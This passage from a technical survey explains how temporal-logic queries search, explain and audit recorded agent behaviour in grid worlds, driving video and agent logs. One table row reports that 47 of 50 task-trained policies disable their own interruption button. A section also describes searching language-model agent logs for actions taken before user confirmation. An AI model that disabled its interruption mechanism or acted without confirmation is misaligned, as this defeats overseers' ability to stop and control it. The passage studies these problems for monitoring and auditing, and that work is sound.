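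They propose approximating a request such as G(x → F y), which is neither, by requiring y within n steps of x. But they write the approximation with strong next, which takes it outside the class again, because a run that ends right after x violates the formula even though one more step could have satisfied it. One of their test formulas, G(¬safe → X safe), has the same problem. Using weak next would fix both formulas.

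Another reward machine keeps the new policy close to the original. At every step, the agent receives +1 if it takes the action the original policy would take, and −c otherwise. The researchers set c to 5. The penalty matters because +1 per step also rewards long runs. In their first environment, the original policy takes a shortest path to its goal. If that path has L steps, following it earns L, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A one-step detour can make the run two steps longer. With c = 0, the longer run would earn L + 1, which is more than the shortest path earns. With c = 5, it would earn L − 4.

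#### Several policies from one training run

The agent now has several rewards to balance, one for staying close to the original policy and one for each formula. Lequen and colleagues look for the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Adding the rewards together instead would require weights, and the user may not know how much of the original behaviour to give up.

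Standard Q-learning estimates the total future reward for each state-action pair as a single number. Pareto Q-learning keeps a set of reward vectors for each pair, and discards a vector when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The researchers use a variant that works with reward machines, so one training run produces the whole range of compromises between objectives. They then list the steps where each new policy differs from the original.

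The method was tested in two small grid worlds. In Cliffwalking, the agent walks from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner, and an episode ends if the agent steps off a cliff. A cell is safe if it is not next to a cliff. In Restaurant, a waiter serves two tables and clears them after they become dirty, which happens five steps after they are served.

| Test | The user's formulas | New policies |
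|---|---|---|
| Cliffwalking 1 | F treasure | one that collects the treasure |
| Cliffwalking 2 | F treasure; G safe | one for each formula, and one for both |
| Cliffwalking 3, treasure on an unsafe cell | F treasure; G safe | one for each formula |
| Cliffwalking 4 | F(safe ∧ X ¬safe ∧ X X safe); G(¬safe → X safe) | one for the first formula, and one for both |
| Restaurant 1 | G ¬(left dirty ∧ right dirty) | one that clears the right table before serving the left |
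| Restaurant 2 | F(left served ∧ right waiting) | one that serves the left table first |

The third Cliffwalking test comes closest to explaining something, because the missing fourth policy shows that the two requests conflict. The first Restaurant test shows that the original policy did its tasks in an inefficient order. That policy takes 27 steps because the waiter serves both tables and then waits for them to become dirty, while the new policy finishes two steps sooner.

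The method has no access to the reward that the original agent learned from, so it can determine which actions have to change but not, in general, how much reward the agent would lose by changing them. A user who asks why the agent ignores the treasure gets a path to the treasure. The path doesn't show whether the agent ignored the treasure because the detour was too long or because it was never rewarded for collecting it.

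Training was quick, converging in about ten and seven seconds in the two Restaurant tests. Lequen and colleagues also report faster convergence than standard Q-learning in three of the Cliffwalking tests, and conclude that adapting a policy is better than training a new one from scratch. The comparison is rather loose, because it measures the growth of the Pareto front for one method and of a single reward for the other. The researchers also had to add memory to the environment for standard Q-learning, which they admit made its task harder.

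The larger limits are that these worlds are small and predictable. The Cliffwalking maps have 54 to 130 states and Restaurant has 576, whereas positions and speeds on the highway vary continuously. There was no user study, so it is unknown whether people learn anything about an agent from its alternatives. The method also needs the complete original policy, because a plan for one route does not specify what to do once the agent leaves it.

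#### Why chance makes "what if" harder

Both grid worlds are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result. In a random environment, one could still train a changed policy and measure how often it succeeds. But a question about a particular episode, such as "would the car behind have braked if the agent had changed lanes?", may have no single answer.

Suppose that the driver behind brakes half the time, whether or not the agent changes lanes. Half of drivers might be cautious and brake in either case, while the rest never brake. Alternatively, half might brake only when the agent changes lanes, and the other half only when it stays. Both accounts predict the same recordings, but they differ on what would have happened in a particular episode. If the agent stayed and the driver braked, the first account implies that the driver would also have braked had the agent changed lanes,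 and the second implies that the driver would not. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, identifies this as a general problem, since many causal models usually fit an MDP and they give different counterfactual probabilities.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses this by planning for the worst case. Its algorithm starts from a recorded path and finds a policy that reaches a required total reward under every model that is still possible, while changing as few actions as possible. It adds a counter to each state to track how many changes are still allowed. The set of models can include combinations that no single causal account would produce, so the algorithm may change more actions than necessary.

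### What each answer guarantees

The methods differ in what they need and in how much a user can conclude from a positive or negative answer.

| Method | What it needs | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recordings, as in ASQ-IT | saved states and predicates | it happened at least once | it happens in at most about 3/N of episodes, with 95% confidence |
| Exact model checking | all transition probabilities and a manageable number of states | its exact probability in the model | its probability in the model is zero |
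| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | a simulator that can start from chosen states, and a list of tasks | every step of it occurred, though perhaps never in one run | the samples contain no such path |
| Lequen and colleagues | the full policy and a small deterministic environment | the environment allows it, and the new policy shows how | training produced no such policy |

When a search finds nothing, the user does not know whether the agent avoids the behaviour or the environment makes it impossible. Training a counterfactual policy could help settle this. If the trained policy satisfies the query, the behaviour is possible and the original agent simply doesn't show it. On the highway, this would require a version of the training method that uses neural networks instead of a table of states, and enough test drives to measure how often the new policy succeeds in random traffic.

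## Where the predicates and the queries come from

Every search described so far needs an expert to code the predicates and a user to think of the query. ASQ-IT computes its predicates from a simulator's saved states, so they are correct whenever the code is. For recordings from real roads, a program has to infer the predicates from sensor data and will get some of them wrong.

### What one wrong label does

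On the ten-frame log, clips 2–5 and 3–5 match L1 ∧ (B U (L3 ∧ Last)), "behind a car in every frame before the last". If the program overlooks the car ahead in frame 4, B is missing there and neither clip matches. If it wrongly detects a car ahead in frame 9, clip 8–10 also matches. The search works correctly in both cases, so checking the automaton would not reveal the error.

Such errors are more likely in longer episodes. Suppose that a program gets B wrong in 1% of frames, at random. If the agent is behind a car throughout a forty-frame episode, all forty labels are right with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%, so a search for G B misses about a third of such episodes. A search for F B would wrongly match about a third of the forty-frame episodes in which the agent is never behind a car, because a single false label is enough for a match.

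An expert can write a more forgiving formula, such as G(B ∨ X_w B), which tolerates gaps of one frame. But it also accepts clips in which the agent really had an open road for one frame, and it doesn't help when a lorry hides the car ahead for two seconds.

### Labels from driving video

*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) evaluates LTLf formulas on real driving video. Its program turns each video frame into a scene graph, whose nodes are objects such as cars and whose edges are relations such as "in the same lane". An object detector finds the objects, a tracker keeps each object's name the same across frames, and simple rules add the relations. The predicates refer to these graphs, and a DFA reads them in sequence.

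One of their queries finds another car cutting in from the right:

beside ∧ (beside U (entering ∧ (entering U (ahead ∧ F ¬ahead))))

Here "beside" means the other car is nearby in the lane to the right, "entering" means it is partly in front, and "ahead" means it is directly in front and close. All three predicates must be true of the same car.

The researchers searched 850 recordings of 15 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The dataset has no labels for such events, so they wrote ordinary rules to identify them from its hand-checked object tracks and maps, then compared the search results with the rules' results. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of returned matches that are correct with the share of all correct matches that the search found. A perfect score is 1.

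| What the program could use | Following another car within 30 m | Cut-in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video only | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Also the dataset's positions and speeds | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Also the dataset's maps | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| The same, ignoring whether it named the right car | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The better scores rely on the same annotations and maps that define the right answers, so they mainly measure agreement between two ways of processing the same data. Someone with only dashcam footage should expect the scores in the top row. With video alone, the program reported car-following in more than 90% of the recordings that contained none.

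Ramdhan and colleagues trace many of the errors to tracking. The tracker lost 34% of the annotated objects and then gave them new names. If this happens during a cut-in, the formula fails because the car that was "beside" appears to be a different car from the one "ahead". ASQ-IT avoids this problem because its simulator keeps track of the cars, and because "behind another car" does not require the other car to be the same one in every frame.

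The dataset's annotations don't cover some properties, such as the weather or whether a school bus has extended its stop sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that can interpret images, labels the recordings for these properties. It does this once, and every later search uses the same labels, so repeating a search gives the same result. The program flagged all seven recordings of a stopped school bus and correctly rejected 99.2% of the recordings without one. But it also flagged seven recordings by mistake, so half of the results a user would see were wrong.

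Comparing the program with rules cannot reveal a mistake in the query if the rules contain the same mistake. The formula for car-following is *following* ∧ F ¬*following*, which requires the following to end before the recording does. A car that follows another until the last frame therefore never matches, and the benchmark uses the same definition. The query for a cut-in with hard braking requires the braking too early. It has the form φ ∧ F(φ ∧ brakes), where φ is the whole cut-in formula. Since φ begins with "beside", the car has to brake while it is still in the next lane, but the dangerous case is braking after the cut-in. Ramdhan and colleagues call writing such formulas labour-intensive and error-prone.

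### Programs as queries

When a self-driving car fails in simulation, engineers can look for real recordings of the same situation to check whether the failure also occurs with real sensor data. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) uses the program that generated the simulation as the query. The program is written in Scenic, a language for describing the starting position and behaviour of each object, with some choices left to chance.

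In the main example, a car follows its lane towards a stationary car and changes lane once the gap is below a threshold, which Scenic picks at random between 1 and 15 metres. A recording matches if the Scenic program could have produced it. At a gap of ten metres, for instance, the car may either stay in its lane or change, because the threshold could be above or below ten.

The algorithm turns each object's behaviour into a state machine and tracks the set of states the machine could be in, as in NFA simulation. To determine which car in the recording corresponds to which object, it tries the possible assignments. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a match of a given length exactly when one exists. Its running time grows roughly linearly with the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects there are up to 40,320 assignments, and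 the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

Scenic programs were designed to generate behaviour, so when one is used as a query, it matches anything it could have produced. The example therefore also matches a car that stays in its lane and never comes within a metre of the stationary car. As a result, a search for evasive lane changes can return clips without a lane change, much as a formula with "if" returns vacuous matches.

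In the experiment, four programs each searched five videos from nuScenes, another driving dataset. The algorithm was right on 16 of the 20 videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, which had to answer from the video and a description in English. The comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do, because both models date from 2024 and they also had to identify the objects correctly. The algorithm's four errors all came from wrong labels, and its proof of correctness assumes that the labels are right. The dataset supplied the positions, but a neural network predicted each car's manoeuvre, and in one video its label for a car turning left switched to a right turn partway through.

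### Queries from examples

If users can recognise a behaviour but not describe it, a program can try to infer the query from clips they accept or reject. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, Quivr, which Mell and colleagues first presented at a conference in 2023. Quivr works on object paths that a tracker has extracted from video.

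Quivr's query language is closer to regular expressions than to LTLf. Its predicates describe whole stretches of a path, and a semicolon joins one stretch to the next. "In Lane 1; anything; in Lane 2" matches a car that starts in Lane 1 and ends in Lane 2. Some predicates contain a number, such as a minimum acceleration. Tuning the numbers in one query by hand can take an hour, according to the Quivr paper.

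Quivr goes through possible queries with the numbers left blank and looks for numbers that fit the examples. Suppose the user accepts a car that speeds up from 0.5 to 0.8 over two frames and rejects one that slows down from 0.9 to 0.6. The query with blanks is "speed at least a; speed at least b", where each part covers one frame and a and b are between 0 and 1.

Raising a or b can only remove matches, so testing one pair of numbers can settle many others. To find the most useful pairs, Quivr uses a quantitative semantics, which replaces true and false with numbers, "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum. If a and b are equal, the accepted car matches up to min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5, and the rejected car matches up to min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6. This rules out two large regions:

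- If a and b are both above 0.5, the query misses the accepted car.
- If a and b are both at most 0.6, the query matches the rejected car.

The pairs that remain have either a ≤ 0.5 and b > 0.6, or a > 0.6 and b ≤ 0.5. Quivr repeats the calculation along the diagonal of each of these rectangles. On the diagonal from (0, 0.6) to (0.5, 1), the accepted car matches up to the halfway point, (0.25, 0.8), while the rejected car stops matching as soon as b exceeds 0.6. Every pair with a between 0 and 0.25 and b between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore fits both examples. Quivr takes the middle of this region, a = 0.125 and b = 0.7.

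An earlier method finds the same boundaries by binary search, repeatedly testing a point and halving the interval. Calculating the boundaries directly was 5.0 times faster on average on a graphics card. On ordinary processors, the published times imply an average speedup of about three times, with almost no gain on one of the 17 tasks.

The tasks involved cars at junctions, mice in a laboratory and simulated ships. Quivr started with two positive and ten negative examples. It then chose 25 more paths for labelling, each time picking the one on which the remaining queries disagreed most. The typical query had an F1 score of at least 0.99 on ten tasks after ten of these paths were labelled, and above 0.9 on fifteen tasks after all 25.

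In one of the two exceptions, a car turns into a lane that another car occupies throughout. The score on this task fell from 0.60 to 0.18 with the extra labels. The correct query has four predicates, but Quivr searched only queries with up to three, so the extra labels could not lead Quivr to it. A user would see only that some query fits all the examples.

People in the studies of temporal logic were also best at judging single paths, which makes examples a promising alternative to menus. But in most of these experiments with examples, the labels came from queries that the researchers had written, not from people. Quivr discards every query that disagrees with any label, so one wrong label could eliminate the right query. Zhang, Daum and colleagues (2023) report in *EQUI-VOCAL* that their related system for scene graphs tolerates noise better than the two systems they compared it with. A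 user of either system still has to find the first positive examples, which is hard if the behaviour is rare.

### Formulas without a question

Query checking finds the missing part of a formula that the user has started. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) described agents' behaviour without requiring a question from the user. They recorded agents playing battles in the computer game StarCraft II, grouped similar episodes, and searched for formulas that describe each group.

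The dataset contained 1,000 episodes each from a trained agent, an expert agent with hand-written rules, and an agent that acted at random. Experts still had to code the 51 features that describe each moment, such as "friendly aircraft present". To compare episodes of different lengths, the program turned each one into a list of numbers recording how often situations occurred and which actions tended to follow which. A standard clustering algorithm then split the trained agent's episodes and the expert agent's episodes into four groups each.

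The candidate formulas came from two templates. One of them is

F(C ∧ X G[0,d;r] A)

which means that condition C is true at some point, and that from the next step the agent does A for d further steps, at least a proportion r of the time. The researchers added this "soft" version of "always" because an agent that does something 95% of the time would almost never satisfy the strict one. The other template describes an action that continues until the agent reaches a goal.

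To choose among the candidates, the program compares p, the share of the group's episodes that satisfy a formula, with q, the share of the random agent's episodes that do. If p is at least q, the score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A formula that is true of every episode of both agents scores 0, so the score filters out facts that hold whatever the agent does. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the score is about 0.8.

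The method worked well on the expert agent. One of that agent's rules was to attack the enemy base with aircraft alone if it had any. In one group, the program found that once aircraft were present, they attacked the base for at least 60 steps in every episode. In another group, it found that the agent's ground troops often did nothing for 200 steps, which fits its rule to wait if no attack looks promising.

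The trained agent destroyed the base in 13% of its episodes, compared with 52% for the expert, and its formulas were harder to interpret. One of its groups contained just two episodes. In the largest group, a leading formula described the agent's ground troops targeting the base after certain enemy units had gone. This formula was true of 70% of episodes, compared with 24% for the random agent, but it had d = 0, so a single step of targeting was enough to satisfy it.

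The scores can mislead when the random agent never satisfies a formula. The program then replaces q = 0 with a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero, judging by the published scores about one in ten billion. A formula therefore scores 10.8 if it is true of half a group's episodes and none of the random agent's episodes, but only 3.4 if it is true of the whole group and about 3.5% of the random agent's episodes. Finding no match in 900 random episodes shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%. If q were 0.3%, the score of 10.8 would drop to about 2.2.

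Grouping the episodes first also means that a formula can score well because of the situations in a group instead of the agent's behaviour, since the program compares each group with all of the random agent's episodes. For example, the top-scoring formula for the expert's cautious group is that a certain enemy building is absent, which usually depends on how the battle was set up. Sequeira and colleagues checked their formulas against the expert's rules and against replays, but did not test whether the formulas help people understand an agent.

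*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents PriTL, a program that searches for a formula that distinguishes good policies from bad ones. PriTL requires a full Markov-chain model of each policy in its environment. It tries LTL formulas in order of size and calculates the exact probability that each one holds in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good policies exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, it returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. Otherwise, it can combine several formulas.

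One test of PriTL used Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which the agent often slips sideways and can fall into holes. Ten good policies had learned to reach a campsite and avoid the holes, and ten bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, PriTL returned P>0.76[G ¬hole], which means the agent avoids the holes with a probability above 0.76. A search for a formula that every good run satisfies and every bad run violates would have failed, because the agent sometimes slips into a hole even under a good policy.

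The formula leaves out the campsite because both groups reach it. PriTL searches for the shortest formula that distinguishes the two groups, and that formula may omit most of what the good policies do. In another test, the good policies had learned to visit campsite a and then campsite b, and the bad ones were less successful at the same task. From ten policies in total, PriTL inferred only that the good ones usually reach b. From larger samples it inferred that they usually reach both, but never the order.

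### Logs of language-model agents

Language-model agents also leave traces. In these agents, a language model repeatedly chooses a tool, a program runs it, and the model receives the result. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) sets out the requirements for a database of these traces. The database would have to preserve the order of events and the structure of each session, including any subagents that the main agent starts. It would also have to search by meaning as well as by exact words, and record which evidence each conclusion came from.

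Order matters in several of the examples. An agent that edits a file, fails a test and edits the same file again may be using a poor strategy, but two edits followed by a failed test are a different pattern. LTLf can express the first order of events as F(edit ∧ F(failed ∧ F edit)), if an expert supplies the predicates "edit" and "failed". Requiring both edits to be to the same file is harder, because the formula has to refer to one particular file throughout, just as the cut-in query has to refer to one particular car.

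Another example is a safety rule that the agent must describe an action and get the user's confirmation before carrying it out. To find sessions in which the agent acts before any confirmation, a user could search for

¬confirmed U (acts ∧ ¬confirmed)

No simple rule can determine whether a message confirms an action, so Zheng and Yang would have a language model judge such predicates. This would again introduce labelling errors, as with the driving videos. Missing a confirmation would produce a false alarm, and mistaking another message for one could hide a real violation.

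These logs also fit the definition of a trace less well than driving episodes do. Subagents can work at the same time, so their events have no single order, and LTLf applies directly only to one branch or to an imposed order. A session also has no clear end, because a user may resume it days later. If the log already contains a failure, F *failed* remains true after the session resumes, but the answer to a query about the last step may change.

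Zheng and Yang present a design rather than a working system, and they report no LTLf queries on such logs. It is an open question how well such queries would work there.

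## Why a clip matches, and whether the match explains the agent

Even with correct labels and a well-formed query, a search returns only clips. A user who watches one may want to know which frames made it match, whether every part of the query contributed to the match, and why the agent behaved as it did. The clip's trace and the query are enough to explain the match, but not the agent's behaviour.

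### A status for every frame

Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, introduced Rule Status Assessment, which gives a rule one of four statuses at each step of a finished run. Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, applied it to reinforcement-learning agents. The statuses are:

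- Active: the rule is true of the run, its condition is true if it is an "if" rule, and the remaining steps still matter to it.
- Satisfied: this is the last step at which the rule is active.
- Inactive: the rule is true of the run, but it is already complete or nothing triggered it.
- Violated: the rule is false of the run.

On the ten-frame log, F L3 is active in frames 1 to 5, satisfied in frame 5 and inactive afterwards. The statuses depend on the whole run, including later frames, so G ¬B ("never behind a car") is violated in all ten frames, even in frame 1, where the agent has an open road. To find the frames that broke the rule, a viewer has to check the status of ¬B at each frame.

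The status of a whole query can be just as unhelpful. Clip 3–5 matches "starts in Lane 1 behind a car, stays behind a car, ends in Lane 3", which is L1 ∧ B ∧ X(B U L3). The rules for each operator give these statuses:

| Formula | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole query, from frame 3 | satisfied | inactive | inactive |
| X(B U L3), from frame 3 | active | satisfied | inactive |
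| B U L3, from frame 4 | | active | satisfied |

The whole query counts as complete in frame 3, two frames before the agent reaches Lane 3, because the method treats an "and" as finished at its first frame if both sides turn out to be true. Brindise and Langbort describe a similar case with the rule that an agent that eventually goes indoors must eventually wash. The rule becomes inactive after step 0, although the agent enters the house at step 8 and washes at step 11, which they admit is less intuitive. The last row of the table is the one worth showing to a user.

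The statuses were more useful for following an agent's training. Brindise and colleagues used a small game in which the agent collects a key, opens a door and takes a treasure. They checked 25 runs against G(key → F door) at two points in training. After iteration 20, the agent opened the door in one run, never reached the key in four, and took the key but never opened the door in the other twenty. After iteration 40, it opened the door in eleven runs. The reward curve showed that the agent was improving but not which step it had learned.

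They also tried the method on a Minecraft run of 3,400 steps, where each request took about two and a half seconds. At step 600, the rule that the agent needs cobblestone and a stick before it can have a stone pickaxe was still active, and the statuses of its parts showed that only the cobblestone was missing. They did not test whether the method helps users. The method also needs the complete run, but this is not a problem for clips because they have already ended.

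### The observations behind a match

Fionda and colleagues give a more exact answer to the question of what made a trace match. Their unit is the observation, which is the presence or absence of one predicate in one frame. Clip 3–5 has three frames and four predicates, so it has twelve observations. They define two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient reason is a set of observations that guarantees the outcome. Every trace of the same length that agrees with the set has the same outcome, and no observation in the set is superfluous.
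- A minimal change is a set of observations whose reversal produces the opposite outcome, again with none superfluous.

Both definitions are for traces that violate a formula. To explain a match, one negates the query.

Clip 3–5 has one sufficient reason for matching the "stays behind" query, made up of four observations: L1 and B in frame 3, B in frame 4, and L3 in frame 5. The clip still matches whatever values the other eight observations take. Reversing any one of the four breaks the match. For example, without B in frame 4, the agent would have an open road before reaching Lane 3.

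Clip 8–10 fails the same query. The sufficient reason is that frame 9 has neither B nor L3. Adding either one would make the clip match.

These examples illustrate a general rule called hitting-set duality. Every sufficient reason shares at least one observation with every minimal change. Clip 3–5 has four minimal changes of one observation each, so its only sufficient reason contains all four observations. In clip 2–4, the agent is behind a car in all three frames. Any one of these observations is therefore a sufficient reason for F B ("behind a car at some point"), and the only minimal change is to remove B from all three frames.

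A change to a trace is minimal if none of its reversals can be left out, even when a different change would need fewer. In the delivery-robot example of Fionda and colleagues, a two-step trace has a request in both steps and a low battery in the second. The robot never delivers or charges, but the rules require it to serve every request and to charge in the step after its battery is low. One minimal change adds a delivery in the first step and removes both the second request and the low battery. None of these three reversals can be left out, but another minimal change has only two. It adds a delivery in the second step and removes the low battery.

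Checking a proposed sufficient reason is DP-complete, meaning it combines a problem in NP with one in coNP. The check must show that no trace agreeing with the whole set has the opposite outcome, and that leaving out any one observation would allow such a trace. Checking a minimal change is coNP-complete. Reversing the observations and testing the new trace is easy, but ruling out that part of the change would have been enough is hard. Finding a single explanation is simpler than these results may suggest, because a program can start with all the observations and try leaving out each one in turn. This takes one solver call per observation, or 160 for a forty-frame clip with four predicates.

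The researchers tested their program on six real event logs, five about travel expenses and one about hospital patients with sepsis. They learned rules from each log, combined them into one formula, and asked why each distinct trace satisfied or violated it. The program had ten seconds to list every explanation. The last four columns of the table show medians for the problems it finished.

| Event log | Problems finished | Sufficient reasons | Observations in each | Minimal changes | Observations in each |
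|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic declarations | 81 of 89 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| International declarations | 181 of 733 | 83 | 6 | 38 | 14 |
| Travel permits | 312 of 1,478 | 177 | 6 | 51 | 20 |
| Prepaid travel costs | 180 of 198 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Requests for payment | 79 of 80 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Sepsis patients | 220 of 844 | 24 | 6 | 50 | 12 |

The program finished 31% of the 3,422 problems. It usually found its first sufficient reason within a tenth of a second and its first minimal change within about a second, but in 155 of the unfinished problems it found no minimal change. One finished problem had 1,087 sufficient reasons, too many for a user to read, so an interface would have to choose one or two. Fionda and colleagues don't say how it should choose. Queries from a menu are much shorter than these learned formulas and should have far fewer explanations.

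They also prove that their minimal changes are the same as the "causes" in a 2025 method by Meng and Alrajeh, whose tool tries sets of observations in order of size. To compare the tools, they used a trace that breaks N rules of the form G(a → X_w b). Each violation has one sufficient reason, that a holds and b does not hold in the next step, but two possible repairs, so the trace has N sufficient reasons and 2^N minimal changes. Meng and Alrajeh's tool ran out of time beyond N = 4, while the new program listed all 4,096 minimal changes for N = 12.

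### Changes that could not happen

The method treats every observation as independent of the others, which is often false on a road. Adding L3 to frame 9 would make clip 8–10 match, but it would also put the agent in two lanes at once. Removing L1 from frame 3 would leave the agent in no lane. For clip 3–5, the eight free observations have 256 possible combinations, and only six put the agent in exactly one lane in every frame.

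Background rules can exclude impossible traces. Let φ be the query and β the rule that the agent is always in exactly one lane. The same program can explain a match if it is run on ¬φ ∧ β, which the matching clip violates. Clip 3–5 then has six minimal changes, all of them possible: the agent could be in either of the other lanes in frame 3 or frame 5, or have no car ahead in frame 3 or frame 4. But the clip now has four sufficient reasons instead of one, because "not in Lane 2 and not in Lane 3" guarantees the same thing as "in Lane 1". A program should therefore treat the lane as one observation with three values.

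Adding a condition to β can simplify the explanation of a failure. If β also includes the condition that the agent moves at most one lane per frame, clip 8–10 fails only because the road is open in frame 9. A person who watched the clip would probably give the same reason.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in business processes, where the aim is to show which changes to a process would alter a machine-learning model's prediction. In the paper's example, a letting agency must run an automated check before any manual one and contact each customer in only one way. Three of five suggested traces break these rules, for example by mixing phone calls with text messages. To prevent this, the method builds a DFA for the rules and replaces a step only with one that leads the DFA to the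 same state. The DFA then accepts the changed trace whenever it accepts the original.

This guarantee rules out many legitimate changes. A DFA for "at most one lane per frame" needs a different state for each lane, so on the highway these replacements could never change the agent's lane. Adding β to the formula avoids this restriction but requires more computation from the solver.

### Parts of a query that do no work

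After iteration 20 of the treasure game, five of the 25 runs satisfied G(key → F door), four of them because the agent never took the key. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and Bacchiani has developed a way to measure it in trained policies.

Bacchiani's main example is FrozenLake, in a version where the agent never slips. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The formula's last clause means that whenever the agent visits a cell called "act", it must visit "reset" then or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without falling into a hole. One visits "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

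To test whether a path's match depends on "reset", Bacchiani replaces "reset" with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, here "false". The last clause becomes G(act → F false), which is equivalent to G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" still satisfies this strengthened formula, so its match does not depend on "reset". The other path satisfies only the original formula, so "reset" was necessary for its match.

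The vacuity score of a policy is the proportion of its successful runs in which the part did no work:

V = 1 − Pr(the run violates the strengthened formula | it satisfies the original)

The score is 1 for a policy that always avoids "act" and 0 for one that always visits both cells. A policy that never satisfies the original formula has no score.

The same test can repair a query. To find only runs in which some part of φ did work, one can search for φ ∧ ¬φ′, where φ′ is the strengthened formula. For φ = G(act → F reset), φ′ is G ¬act, so the repaired query is

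F act ∧ G(act → F reset)

The repair is to add "eventually act". On the highway, "whenever the agent is behind a car, it reaches Lane 3 then or later" becomes F B ∧ G(B → F L3). Without F B, the formula matches 24 of the log's 45 clips, and only four of those matches are vacuous. Vacuous matches are still a problem because they are short and ASQ-IT's search picks the shortest matches. Without F B or limits on length, it would return frames 1, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 as single-frame clips, and the agent isn't behind a car in any of them. With F B, it returns frames 4–5 and 8–10.

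ASQ-IT's menus avoid "if", but they can still produce constraints that don't affect whether a clip matches. For example, a user might ask for clips that start in Lane 1 behind a car and end in Lane 2, with "behind a car" staying constant. The formula is L1 ∧ B ∧ X(B U L2). Clip 3–4 matches, but it would also match with "false" in place of the second B, because the agent is already in Lane 2 in the clip's second frame. The shortest match for a move between neighbouring lanes always has two frames, so there are no frames in between for the constraint to restrict. The clip shows that the agent was behind a car when the lane change started, but a user could easily take it as evidence that the agent stayed behind one.

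### What the audit found in trained policies

Bacchiani's own interest is in formulas that serve as specifications. A high probability of satisfying the specification may look like evidence that it shaped the policy, so Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward and compared them. One reward was for the ordinary task only. Another paid the agent at the end of each run that satisfied the formula. The last, called shaping, added rewards along the way for getting closer to satisfying it. The audit sorts the results into six regimes:

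| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | equally successful policies differ in how often a clause does work | the "reset" clause in FrozenLake |
| Invariance | the clause has the same role whatever the reward | no taxi policy enters the situation that requires a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | the role varies, but the kind of reward does not explain why | office robots fetch coffee and mail in either order |
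| Trade-off | the task reward and the formula favour different policies | 47 of 50 policies trained on the task alone disable their own interruption button, and none of the others do |
| Learnability split | only some rewards lead to a satisfying policy | in a grid with coloured cells, shaping succeeds in 28 of 28 training runs and the other rewards in none |
| Ablation hazard | the proposed test of a clause's influence is invalid | most parts of published formulas |

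In FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each reward and compared each policy's vacuity score with the average for similarly successful policies. The end-of-run reward raised vacuity by 0.24 on average and shaping lowered it by 0.17, while the task reward had no clear effect. Some successful policies have a score of 0, so the map does not force the clause to be idle. Bacchiani also proves that the end-of-run reward and shaping have the same optimal policies, so the difference between them must come from which of several equally good policies the learner reaches.

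The evidence for invariance is weaker in the taxi example. Bacchiani attributes such results to the environment, but the taxi result rests on five training runs per reward. Fifteen similar policies don't rule out a successful policy that behaves differently. Ruling one out requires calculating the lowest vacuity score that any successful policy can reach, which Bacchiani calls the environmental floor.

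Bacchiani's theorem shows why we often can't tell whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, retraining, and comparing the policies. Suppose that every run satisfying the strong formula also satisfies the weak one, and that some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy earns the maximum reward for both formulas, so training on either one can produce it. If the two training runs produce different policies, the learner may again have reached different optimal policies by chance. In FrozenLake, weakening "reset" to "true" removes the last clause, and both eight-move paths are optimal before and after the change.

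Influence can sometimes be measured despite the theorem. In a further experiment, one formula required a visit to "act" and another forbade it, so no policy could be optimal for both. All 100 training runs reached their own objective, and the two groups behaved very differently. This confirms that the measurement can detect an effect, but the difference was expected because agents rewarded for visiting a cell should learn to visit it. The experiment does not show whether the "reset" clause had any influence.

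To measure how common the problem is, Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications without training any policies. They contain 4,526 parts that one could weaken. For 3,482 of these, weakening the part gives the same formula as weakening some other part. Another check flagged 1,297 parts as necessary for the whole formula to be true. At least 884 parts failed both checks, and only 631 (14%) passed the initial screening. The figure of 3,482 is probably due in large part to how the audit counts nested parts. In F(a ∧ F b), for instance, replacing either b or F b with "true" gives F a. Still, anyone who weakens a clause by default is likely to run an invalid experiment.

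Most of this does not apply to searching recordings, because a user who writes a query after training knows that it had no influence on the policy. The strengthening test and the environmental floor do still apply. If a clause would be idle under every successful policy, we learn nothing about this particular agent by finding it idle.

### Why the agent behaved so

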